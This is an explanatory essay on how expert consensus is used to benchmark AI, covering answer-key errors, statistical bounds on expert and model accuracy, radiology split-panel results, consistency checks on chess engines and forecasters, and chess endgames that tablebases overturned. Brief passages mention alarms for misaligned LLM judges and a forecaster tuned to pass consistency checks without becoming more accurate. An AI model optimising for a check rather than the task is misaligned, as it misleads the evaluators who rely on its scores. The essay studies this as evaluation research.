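# Human expert consensus as a benchmark for AI capability

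## How experts are used to measure machines

Many tests of artificial intelligence measure a program against human experts. Some count how often the program gives the same answer as the experts, and others compare its results with the experts' results on the same task. Both kinds of test can mislead when the experts are wrong. For example, chess textbooks once said that a certain defence with a lone knight against two bishops was a draw, but a complete computer calculation later showed that the bishops win. A quiz based on those textbooks would have marked a program wrong for giving the correct answer, and the program's score would not have shown the mistake.

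In a newer example, the fault lay in the marking rather than with mistaken experts. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 took CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. The model did well, and its score then had to be raised because its answers exposed errors in the marking procedure people had built. In both examples, right answers were marked wrong, and someone had to look outside the test to find out.

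### Answer keys and baselines

Expert judgement can supply the answer key, the answers a test counts as right. A panel may vote on each question, or the test's makers may copy the answers from textbooks. For open-ended work, experts write a rubric (a list of marking criteria) or rate each piece on a scale.

The rule for combining many opinions into one answer key deserves more attention than it usually gets. Kucharski's main example is GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 categories of emotion. Its makers kept a tag if at least two annotators had chosen it. Five people tagged one of the comments, each differently, and "approval" was the only tag chosen twice. The key therefore recorded an emotion that three of the five had not seen. A language model trained on the key matched it better than 87% of the annotators did, but at first did poorly on other sets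 of emotion labels. In Kucharski's view, the model had at best learned the makers' rule for combining opinions. These annotators were not specialists, but the same rule could produce the same oddity with a panel of specialists.

The other use of experts is to set a standard of performance. Testers record experts' exam scores, how long they take to do a job, or how often they win, and these results form the expert baseline. A program that does better than the best human experts at a stated task is superhuman at that task, but not necessarily at others. Testers often combine the two uses, for example by giving doctors and a program the same exam and grading it with a key written by other doctors. Errors in the key then distort the baseline too, because a doctor who correctly disagrees with the key loses marks.

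### Agreement, accuracy and outside checks

A system's agreement score is the share of questions on which it gives the same answer as the key or the experts. Its true accuracy is the share it answers correctly, regardless of the key. The two can differ when there is a key error, meaning a question for which the key is wrong.

Researchers routinely report the first number as if it were the second. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, describes the usual procedure. Several experts label the test cases separately, and the researchers measure inter-expert agreement, meaning how often two experts working apart give the same answer. If it is too low, they refine the rating process and try again. Once it is high enough they treat the labels as truth and score the system against them. Lehner objects that this takes for granted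 that the experts are more accurate than the system, which is often the very thing in doubt. He adds that on hard problems about the only way to raise agreement is to pick easy cases, and these no longer represent the task. (The next section takes up the arithmetic of imperfect keys.)

To tell agreement from accuracy one needs an outside check, a way to settle the right answer without asking experts for their opinion. Such checks differ a good deal in strength. Roughly from strongest to weakest:

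1. A proof or a complete calculation. Anyone with the training, or a proof-checking program, can go through a proof line by line. Where the possibilities are finite and few enough, a computer can work through all of them.
2. A direct measurement. When Francis Galton reported on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, the scales settled the matter.
3. The results of games. Nobody disputes who won, but a win shows only that one player did better over the whole game, and luck can decide any single one. It takes many games to compare two players, and even then the results do not say which move was best in a given position.
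4. A simulation, in which a program plays a situation out thousands of times and averages the results. The answer is only as good as the program's play.
5. A later event, such as a patient's recovery or the failure of a forecast. Events come late, they have many causes, and people who act on a prediction may change what happens.

The weaker checks reintroduce expert opinion. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, point out that medicine may begin by judging a drug on whether patients survive, a crude measure, and later replace survival with physiological signs. Experts supply the theory that connects those signs to survival.

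Some work can't be checked against an outcome. Weiss and colleagues ask what outcome could show the quality of a film review, an instructor's grade or a magistrate's sentence. To measure the quality of such work, a tester must ask experts in the field.

Asking experts is often sensible, because one person's bias may offset another's. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* gives this reason for preferring, other things equal, a view that several experts share. In Galton's competition to guess the weight of an ox, the guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Weiss and colleagues tested consensus as a standard on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did difficult mental arithmetic, and the researchers ranked them twice, by closeness to the right answers and by closeness to the group's average answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.70, where 1 would mean the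 same order. For twelve experienced golfers putting at a target, the correlation was 0.89. These are small samples of college students on simple tasks, and Weiss and colleagues conclude that consensus can stand in for the truth provided that people do the task reasonably well.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

That condition is hard to check, since a tester who lacks an outside check cannot look up whether people do the task well. Psychologists have tried to find signs that would help. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition served them well. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they found to their surprise that they agreed on most points. Skilled judgement needs a regular environment, with valid cues to what is going on or what will happen next.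 It also needs an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not describe how. People who predict the price of a single share fail the first condition, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. Long-range political forecasters seem to fail it too. The experts Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

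Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being good at some parts of a job and not at others, and they think most professionals have it. Neither the professional nor an onlooker can easily tell which parts are which, and confidence is little help because a wrong intuition feels much like a right one.

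Whether experts can write a reliable answer key depends on the particular kind of question, not only on their profession. Even a chess master may seldom or never reach the endgame of two bishops against a knight, and a player who draws it can't tell from the result that a win was possible. Kahneman and Klein therefore seem too generous when they say that chess is among the few activities in which a master will not meet a genuinely new challenge.

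These conditions help a tester judge whether an expert has skill, but not whether a machine has more. Kahneman and Klein report a 2000 review of 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals with mechanical rules for combining the same sort of evidence. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. Kahneman and Klein expect machines to do better where cues are so weak that people apply them inconsistently, and where the environment is so predictable that people do worse only because their attention lapses. The mechanical methods in the review were far simpler than current AI systems. Lehner's complaint about the usual procedure rests partly on the same research.

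Choosing the experts also requires judgement. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers who study professionals in the field mostly rely on colleagues' opinions to identify experts; ratings based on results, such as those of chess players, are rare. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five signs an outsider might use to recognise a reliable expert, including a good track record and the agreement of other experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects that these signs either pass along existing trust or require the very knowledge the outsider lacks. A track record seems to deserve more credit than this when it can be checked independently, but the objection is hard to answer when it can't.

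### Whether consensus shows accuracy

In 1974 Hillel Einhorn argued that agreement among experts is a mark of expertise. This implies, according to Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, that experts who fail to agree lack expertise. David Weiss and James Shanteau later criticised the use of consensus as a substitute for correct answers, because people may agree on poor ones. Their 2003 paper, *Empirical assessment of expertise*, had already proposed a test that looks at one judge at a time. A good judge responds differently to different cases, and responds the same way when a similar case recurs. Weiss and Shanteau regard both traits as necessary, but neither guarantees accuracy, since a judge who reacts reliably to an irrelevant feature would pass.

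Experts can agree and still be wrong. If a question has only one right answer and the panel disagrees, at least one expert must be wrong, but a lone dissenter may still be right.

Kutchukian and colleagues asked 19 medicinal chemists to pick, from about 4,000 small molecules, those worth developing towards a drug. Statistical models could predict most of the chemists' choices fairly well, which suggests that each chemist was consistent. But the chemists valued the same properties differently, and what little they agreed on was mostly which molecules to avoid. A majority vote would still have produced an answer key, but it would have reflected little agreement, and the study did not follow the molecules to see whose choices turned out well.

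The largest body of evidence on agreement comes from panels whose members estimated quantities that later became known. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 such panels, with 698 experts. Each expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. Cooke tested whether the experts whose ranges most often caught and missed the same true values as their colleagues' ranges were also better judges of their own uncertainty. Averaged over the panels, there was almost no relation (a correlation of −0.08). But in panels that were accurate as a whole, the experts who agreed more were more accurate, and in inaccurate panels they were less accurate. Cooke concedes that this is hardly surprising, and it is partly built into the measure, because an expert who agrees with mostly accurate colleagues will tend to be accurate too. Anyone who wants to infer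 accuracy from agreement must therefore first know whether the panel is accurate.

### Where shared errors come from

Experts do not err independently, so a large panel is more likely to agree on a wrong answer than it would be if they did. Cooke notes that scientists on a panel have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other. If a textbook is wrong, everyone who learned from it can give the same wrong answer without conferring. In the 40 panels, the average correlation between two experts' errors was 0.39, a moderate tendency to err in the same direction.

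A majority can agree on an answer that simple arithmetic shows to be wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at the most selective American universities, and about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, say the ball costs ten cents. It costs five cents, so an answer key made by majority vote at the second group of universities would be wrong. Training does not always prevent intuitive errors. In an early study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, experienced statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, chose unsuitable sample sizes when they relied on intuition, even though they knew the rules.

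Errors of this kind last longest where feedback is rare. An analyst whose ten-year forecast fails learns of it late, if at all, and can usually find a reason for the failure. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so infected the patients with the disease. Colleagues who compared the predictions with later events would have found them excellent.

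People also defer to one another or keep quiet. Kahneman and Klein describe how doubts and objections gradually disappear as an organisation commits to a plan. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes experts who deliberately hid a disagreement. A 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation presented leading geneticists as united, although they differed widely over what dose was safe. The geneticists feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. Discussion alone does not solve this. Lehner cites evidence that on many tasks a team's joint judgement is not much more accurate than that of a randomly chosen member.

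Miller proposes asking what best explains a consensus. Shared knowledge is the best explanation when the people who agree apply the same standards of evidence, several lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. These conditions are all matters of degree. Five specialists who trained in the same programme and work from the same manual therefore provide less evidence by agreeing than five independent specialists would. They provide even less if the junior specialists heard the senior one's answer before giving their own.

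## What agreement with experts can and cannot prove

### How much a vote adds

If fifteen experts each answer yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 95% of the time. With three such experts the figure would be 78%, and with five, 84%. The majority of fifteen is wrong only when at least eight experts miss the same question, which rarely happens if their errors are independent.

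Suppose fifteen experts all look up the answer in the same textbook, which is right 70% of the time. They are all right or all wrong together, so their majority vote is right 70% of the time, no better than one expert. If they instead answered independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. Most panels are probably somewhere in between. If the experts follow the textbook on half the questions and answer independently on the other half, the majority is right about 82.5% of the time.

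A panel can lose some of the benefit of voting even without a shared source. The 70% is an average over questions, and on some, such as the bat-and-ball problem, the natural answer is wrong. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the remaining quarter, the trap questions, which again averages 70%. If fifteen experts answer separately, their majority gets only 21% of the trap questions right, and about 80% of the whole test. On a trap question, the panel does worse than one expert picked at random, and a bigger panel would do even worse.

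### What key errors do to a score

If 10% of the expert answer key for a yes/no test is wrong, a system that never errs scores 90%. A system that is right 98% of the time, with errors independent of the key's, scores 88.4%. It agrees with the key when both are right (0.98 × 0.9 = 88.2% of questions) and when both are wrong (0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%), since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. A system that gives the same answers as the experts, mistakes included, scores 100%.

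| System | True accuracy | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Errors unrelated to the key's | 98% | 88.4% |
| Copies the key exactly | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the key, plus 5% errors of its own | 85% | 95% |

The least accurate of these systems beats the perfect one by five points. On any yes/no test the relation is:

agreement score = 1 − system's error rate − key's error rate + 2 × share of questions on which both are wrong

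Without an outside check, a tester can't tell how a system did on the questions where the answer key is wrong. If the tester knows that 10% of the key's answers are wrong, but not which ones, a score of 88.4% means only that the system's true accuracy is between 78.4% and 98.4%.

If the errors are independent, they do much less harm. With 10% key errors, each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.8 points to the score, so the key errors bring the scores closer together but don't change the ranking. This helps to explain a theorem that Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved about how to use a fixed number of labels. To find the better of two yes/no classifiers, it is best to collect one label each for many items rather than several labels each for fewer items. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) of Google Research reported simulations that support the same approach when the aim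 is to match a majority vote. When the aim is to capture the range of human opinion, they found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that testers often need more than ten. But adding items doesn't correct errors that the system and the experts share. It only makes the misleading score more precise, and filtering the questions can raise the share of key errors further, as the section on expert-written exams describes.

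A machine can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two experts each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly, a system answers 98% correctly, and all their errors are independent. The experts will agree with each other on 82% of the questions, while the system will agree with each expert on 88.4%. Many researchers nevertheless treat inter-expert agreement as the highest score any machine could reach, usually without proof, as Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) point out in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*.

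When the correct label is uncertain, there is a limit to how accurately any classifier can predict it. *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the lowest possible error rate by taking the probability of the less likely label for each item and averaging over the items. If seven in ten labellers would call a blurred picture a cat, and the test uses one labeller's answer, the best possible program will still be wrong 30% of the time on such pictures. An error rate below the limit is a reason for suspicion, because the program may have adapted to that particular test set.

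### Bounds that need no answer key

Xu, Walder and Xu asked whether people could show that a model is more accurate than they are when nobody has the true answers. Their method compares how often the experts agree with each other to how often the model agrees with the experts' pooled answer, both of which a tester can observe.

The experts' agreement puts an upper bound on their average accuracy. Each question has one right answer, so two experts agree whenever both are right, and their agreement rate is at least the rate at which both are right. Xu and colleagues then assume that if one expert is right, another is no less likely to be right than usual. This seems reasonable, since experts tend to find the same questions easy. Under that assumption, both are right at least as often as the product of their two accuracies. Averaging over every pair gives the theorem:

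average expert accuracy ≤ √( (1/K²) × sum of the agreement rates of all K² pairs )

Here K is the number of experts, and the sum includes each expert's 100% agreement with themselves. Suppose there are three experts, and any two of them agree 81% of the time. Of the nine ordered pairs, three are self-pairs at 1 and six are at 0.81. The average is 0.873, so the experts' average accuracy is at most the square root of that, or 93.5%.

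The self-pairs inflate the bound when there are few experts. Leaving them out gives √0.81 = 90%, and Xu and colleagues use this version in practice as an approximation. It isn't strictly a bound, because the experts' average accuracy can exceed it. For example, if one expert is always right on yes/no questions and another is right half the time, they agree half the time. The formula without self-pairs then gives √0.5 = 71%, although their average accuracy is 75%.

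A cruder argument needs no assumption about how the experts' errors are related. When two experts disagree, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 19% of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 19%, so their average accuracy is at most 90.5%. For three experts, this bound is tighter than the theorem's 93.5%. At this level of agreement, the theorem gives a tighter bound only with 22 or more experts.

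For the model, Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound:

model's agreement with the pooled answer ≤ model's true accuracy

The model loses credit when it is right and the pooled answer is wrong, and gains false credit when both give the same wrong answer. The theorem holds if the lost credit is at least as large as the false credit. Formally, it assumes that when the pooled answer is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one, which is true even of random guessing.

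If the lower bound on the model's accuracy is above the upper bound on the experts' average accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average expert. Suppose three independent experts are each right on 90% of yes/no questions. Any two of them agree on 82% of the questions, which gives an upper bound of 93.8% on their average accuracy. Their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. A model with 98% true accuracy would match that vote on 95.3% of questions, enough to pass this test. Xu and colleagues call such a model superhuman, but the test compares it only with the average panel member. The best member or the majority vote could still be more accurate than the model.

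The assumptions were tested on two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers looked at 100 computer-generated images per task, naming the most common colour in one task and the most common shape in the other. Both assumptions held. On the shape task, for example, a worker was right 54% of the time overall and 59% of the time when another worker was right. When the workers' pooled answer on a shape was wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time. But the models had learned from other generated images, not from the workers, so they had little chance to pick up the workers' mistakes.

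Xu and colleagues then applied the bounds to published results on language tasks with no known answers. In one task, five annotators per item had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators' average accuracy was at most 90.4%, while SemBERT, a 2020 model, matched the pooled labels on 91.9% of items. With 10,000 items, the confidence that the model was better was above 99.9%. On a test of sorting sentences into positive and negative, another model was also ahead, by 97.1% to 96.0%, but with only 1,821 items the confidence was at most 62%.

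These language results are weaker evidence than the confidence figures suggest. The figures account for chance in the choice of test items, but they depend on the assumption that the model doesn't share the annotators' errors. That assumption may be false, because models of this kind typically learn from labels that similar annotators supplied.

A model that shares the experts' errors can pass the test when it should fail. Suppose fifteen experts are each right 98% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are traps. Their average accuracy is 86.4%. A model that always gives the more popular answer gets every trap wrong, so its true accuracy is 80%. Yet it matches the experts' majority vote on 95.7% of questions, which exceeds the method's upper bound of 93.9% on the experts' average accuracy. A tester using the method would wrongly conclude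 that the model is better than the experts. Xu and colleagues warn that their assumptions may fail, for instance if annotators collude, and they advise testers to collect true answers to some questions as a check.

When experts agree on everything, the upper bound on their accuracy is 100%, and no model can exceed it. Comparing their answers with each other therefore cannot reveal errors they all learned from the same textbook. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) makes the general point that disagreement rules out some levels of accuracy, while complete agreement rules out none.

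Disagreement can still show that graders are not accurate enough. Suppose an organisation requires its graders to be right at least 90% of the time, and two graders disagree on a quarter of the papers. If both met the standard, they could disagree on at most a fifth, so at least one falls short. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds similar alarms for language models that grade other models. These alarms never go off falsely, but they may fail to go off when every judge is bad.

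### When the experts are split

So far the pooled answer has counted the same whether the experts were unanimous or divided three to two. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that a tester should separate these cases. They describe an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If a share p of a panel chose the majority answer, then another expert with similar training will also choose it with probability p. Hence:

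expected agreement score = p, with a standard error of √( p(1 − p) / N ) over N questions

Where panels split three to two, the probability p that a further expert matches the key on a given question is 0.6. On 100 such questions, that expert has a 98% chance of matching the key on at least 50, but only about 2 chances in 100,000 of matching it on 80 or more. Where nine in ten experts agree, the chance of reaching 80 rises to 99%. Someone who guesses yes or no at random can expect to score 50% in both cases, so an expert's expected lead over a guesser is 10 percentage points on the split questions and 40 on the nine-in-ten questions.

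Another common measure makes experts look worse still. The F1 score combines precision (how many of the reported cases are real) with recall (how many of the real cases get reported), and ranges from 0 to 1. If m is the share of positive cases in the key, the coin-toss model gives:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

When 1% of patients have a condition, an expert who correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones has an F1 score of 0.15, but scores 90% on plain agreement. The F1 score is low because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones, so most of the expert's positive reports are false alarms.

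Elangovan and colleagues tested the coin-toss model on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labelled each of 500 test images, and their majority vote was the answer key. Three other radiologists supplied the expert baseline, and four AI models answered the same questions. Averaged over nine findings, the three radiologists matched the key 95% of the time when the panel of five was unanimous, and 63% of the time when it split three to two. The coin-toss model had predicted close to 100% and 60%.

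Here are the agreement scores for two of the findings (support devices are things like tubes and pacemakers):

| Finding | Panel's vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| | 4 of 5 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 71% |
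| | 5 of 5 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |

For support devices, Gemini 3 is five points behind the radiologists on the split X-rays and 26 points behind on the unanimous ones. A test made up of disputed images would have hidden this large weakness. Such a test can also hide differences between models. The older Gemini 2.5 looked as good as Gemini 3 or better on the split X-rays, but Gemini 3 was ahead on the unanimous ones.

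The result for enlarged hearts is less convincing. Elangovan and colleagues stress that Gemini 3 nearly matches the radiologists' F1 score over all the images (0.66 against 0.68) but scores only half as high as they do on the unanimous ones (0.35 against 0.70). Only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few images could have changed the result a lot. On the plain agreement score, the gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists grows only from three points to seven, and the gap for GPT-5.1 shrinks slightly.

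Results on other data mostly fit the pattern. On one set of sentence pairs, four language models scored 50% to 61% where annotators had split three to two, and 69% to 89% where they were unanimous. In about 200,000 mammogram screenings, an AI system trailed doctors by 25 points where the two original readers had disagreed and by 42 points where they had agreed. But no other doctor had read those mammograms, and Elangovan and colleagues took the "human" answers from the same labels that made up the answer key. This guaranteed a perfect human score wherever the two readers agreed.

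Elangovan and colleagues go further and say that where p is 0.6, any classifier, human or machine, should be expected to score 60%, and that a machine that does better may just be lucky. That seems wrong. If 60% of all radiologists would say yes to each X-ray in a set, a program that always answers yes will match the majority of a five-person panel 68% of the time, while a single radiologist who votes like the rest will match it only 54% of the time. The program does better by predicting radiologists' usual answer, which requires no knowledge of the disease. The language model from the previous section that matched the GoEmotions labels better than most of the annotators may have done something similar.

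The coin-toss model also describes only agreement, not truth. If every radiologist has learned the same mistake, the panel will be unanimous, p will be 1, and the next radiologist will score 100%. Sorting questions by agreement therefore selects those where the key is most repeatable, which may not be those where it is most often correct. If experts are reliable when unanimous, this is a good way to expose a weak system. It is much less useful for testing a system that may be better than the experts. Such a system could improve on them most on the disputed questions, where the key barely separates good answers from bad, and on the unanimous questions it can at best match their score.

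### Catching errors without a key

Some mistakes can be found without an answer key, because a system's answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes searching for such contradictions in systems whose answers people can't otherwise grade. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second forecast is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

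Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations across orientations, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68%, then at zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended, a blunder that allowed checkmate. An amateur can recognise these errors despite being unable to beat the engine.

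Such failures were rare, and more computation reduced them only slowly. Eight times as much search cut their number by a factor of three to about seven. A program that deliberately looked for bad positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random positions may reflect the sampling as much as the engine.

Language models did worse, although the ones in this study are now old. In 11% of pairs, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. It failed a harder check involving conditional probabilities 59% of the time, by a similar threshold. GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions on 1,560 defendants, and in 78 cases it would have refused bail to the actual defendant but granted it to one with a worse criminal record.

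Passing a consistency check proves very little. A chess program that called every position a draw would pass all the chess checks, and a forecaster that answered 50% to every question would never contradict itself about an event and its opposite. Fluri and colleagues note that the same is true of software testing in general, where finding no bugs doesn't mean there are none.

Consistency might still be a sign of accuracy, even if it doesn't prove it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistency by how much a gambler could profit from it. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone who bets against both is sure to make money. On questions whose outcomes had since become known, the more consistent forecasters also made more accurate predictions. The correlation was above 0.9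 for some checks and weak for others.

Two details limit what a tester can conclude from this. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% every time, which may have removed some that were consistent but useless. They also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks it was built for but not on others, and its predictions were no more accurate. Consistency seems to accompany skill in ordinary models, but it may stop being informative once developers train for it.

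In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. They compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, not fewer, even after allowing for scores on a medical exam. With only ten models, this result is suggestive at best, and within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. Much of the effect also depended on one of the twelve tests, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that reliably approves its own incomplete answers will score well on consistency, but it may also regularly leave out warnings that patients need.

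## Chess endgames that textbooks got wrong

Computers have worked out the exact result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, so testers don't need the consistency checks they fall back on when they lack the right answers. Players had already spent centuries publishing their own verdicts on these endgames, and testers can now look up where those verdicts were wrong.

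### How a tablebase proves a result

The builder of an endgame tablebase works backwards from checkmate. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, describes how a program finds every position in which White can force a win:

1. List every way of placing the chosen pieces on the board. For six pieces without pawns there are about 6.2 billion, once rotations and reflections of the same position count as one.
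2. Mark the positions in which White, to move, can give checkmate at once.
3. Find the positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a marked position. A single move that leads elsewhere is an escape, and rules the position out.
4. Take back one White move from each position found in step 3. White can win the resulting positions in two moves, so mark them too.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for wins in three moves, four moves and so on, until a round adds nothing new.

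If a position is still unmarked at the end, White cannot force a win from it. Every White move either stalemates Black, which is a draw, or allows a reply that leads to another unmarked position, so Black can keep avoiding defeat indefinitely. The program then repeats the process with the colours reversed. If neither side can force a win, the position is a draw.

Captures and promotions change the set of pieces, so builders have to solve the simpler endings first. When a bishop takes the last knight, for example, the program looks up the result in its table for two bishops against a lone king.

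The program considers every legal move, without anyone judging who stands better. Anyone can check an entry. If the table gives a position as mate in 30, White must have a move after which every Black reply allows mate in 29 or fewer. But the proof holds only if the program is correct. Müller and Haworth (2013) mention in *Rook versus Bishop* that the first six-piece tablebase, from 1987, had a few errors in rare positions, though none that mattered for the game its makers were studying.

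### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which the defender's king and knight stand side by side near a corner. They wrote that two bishops usually beat a knight, but cannot win if the defender reaches a position like this one. They gave no analysis, but every authority since had agreed with them, according to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in *EG*, a magazine for composers and students of endgames.

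"Every authority" is a slight exaggeration, because the magazine's editor, John Roycroft, had questioned the verdict. In 1972 he showed that the bishops can force the defender out of the corner. It looked to him as if the defender could then set up the same position in another corner, but he wasn't sure. In 1981 the English player Jonathan Speelman still listed the position as unresolved but "probably a draw", according to Next Chess Move's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*.

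In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories who had built the chess computer Belle, asked Roycroft which five-piece ending it should examine. Roycroft had no doubt that it should be two bishops against a knight. Belle's calculation showed that the bishops win from the Kling and Horwitz position and from nearly every other position, apart from some in which the defender can draw quickly. In the longest wins, White needs 66 moves to capture the knight.

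Roycroft went through Belle's lines and divided the longest win into phases. White spends about a dozen moves freeing the bishops from a corner while the defender heads for the Kling and Horwitz position, and then forces the defender out of it. The next 23 or so moves were in no book, and Roycroft found them at times marked by "excruciating slowness and mystery". During this phase the defender repeatedly comes close to safety in another corner. White wins the knight in the last dozen moves. Roycroft had thus solved the easier part of the problem in 1972, and the old verdict was wrong about the part he had judged by appearances.

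He found the demonstration convincing but warned against blindly trusting computers in new areas, and he noted that the true maximum might be 67. Stiller cites a second, independent computer analysis that refuted Kling and Horwitz.

Players could learn from the result. At the Linares tournament in 1992, Speelman and the Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman adjourned a game that could lead to this ending. *A Database as a Second* describes how Timman prepared using published computer analysis and won.

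### The 50-move rule

A chess player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The rule is meant to stop players from continuing forever in a position that can't be won. A tournament player may therefore be unable to complete a theoretical win that takes 66 moves without captures, because the opponent can claim a draw first.

FIDE, the international chess federation, had already allowed extra moves for a few endings that analysts believed needed them. In 1984 its rules allowed 100 moves for each of three such endings. In 1989, after Thompson's results, it cut the allowance to 75 moves but extended the list to six endings, including two bishops against a knight. Computers kept finding longer wins, and in 1992 FIDE abolished all the exceptions. Correspondence players, by contrast, can claim a win based on a seven-piece tablebase, however many moves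 the win needs.

The question "Can White win?" can have two correct answers, depending on whether the 50-move rule applies. If a test doesn't specify this, it could mark a correct answer wrong even if its author made no mistake about chess.

The bishops need only 45 moves to win from Kling and Horwitz's position, so the fifty-move rule doesn't make it a draw if the last capture has just happened. The defender can claim a draw only if enough moves have already been played since that capture.

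### General rules that were wrong

Tablebases have overturned the accepted verdict on several whole endings. In this table, "longest win" is the number of moves White needs, in the worst case, to give mate or reach a simpler winning ending:

| Ending | Accepted verdict | Tablebase result | Longest win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bishops v knight | Draw if the defender reaches the Kling and Horwitz position | Win | 66 |
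| Queen v two bishops | Draw | Win | 71 |
| Queen and bishop v two rooks | Draw | Win | 85 |
| Rook and bishop v two knights | Draw | Win | 223 |
| Queen and two pawns (on the g- and h-files) v queen | Win | Usually a draw if the defending king is well placed | |

The mistaken verdict on queen against two bishops lasted longest. Alessandro Salvio called the ending a draw in 1634, Giovanni Lolli agreed in 1763, and nobody seriously changed the assessment until Thompson's work in the 1980s. Lolli knew the ending well enough to discover the only position in it where White draws if it is White's turn and wins if it is Black's.

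Four of the five verdicts mistook a win for a draw, probably because a position looks drawn to an analyst who searches for a win and doesn't find one. The longer the win, the more analysts will miss it. Experts would make the same mistake even if they had never read each other's books.

Friedrich Amelung, who edited a chess column in Riga, correctly judged that rook and bishop generally win against two knights. He published a long analysis of the ending in 1902 and returned to it in 1908, calling the defence hopeless. The former world champion Max Euwe, in his large 1940 work on endgames, granted the stronger side excellent chances but thought that Amelung's claim seemed untrue. Most of the standard manuals, whose writers had read each other's books, also denied that the ending was a general win. In 1972 Roycroft described it as "known to be a draw" and called two bishops against a knight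 "controversial or unknown". Both endings are wins, although the win with rook and bishop can take 223 moves. A panel vote at any time between Amelung's death in 1909 and the computer analysis would probably have gone against him.

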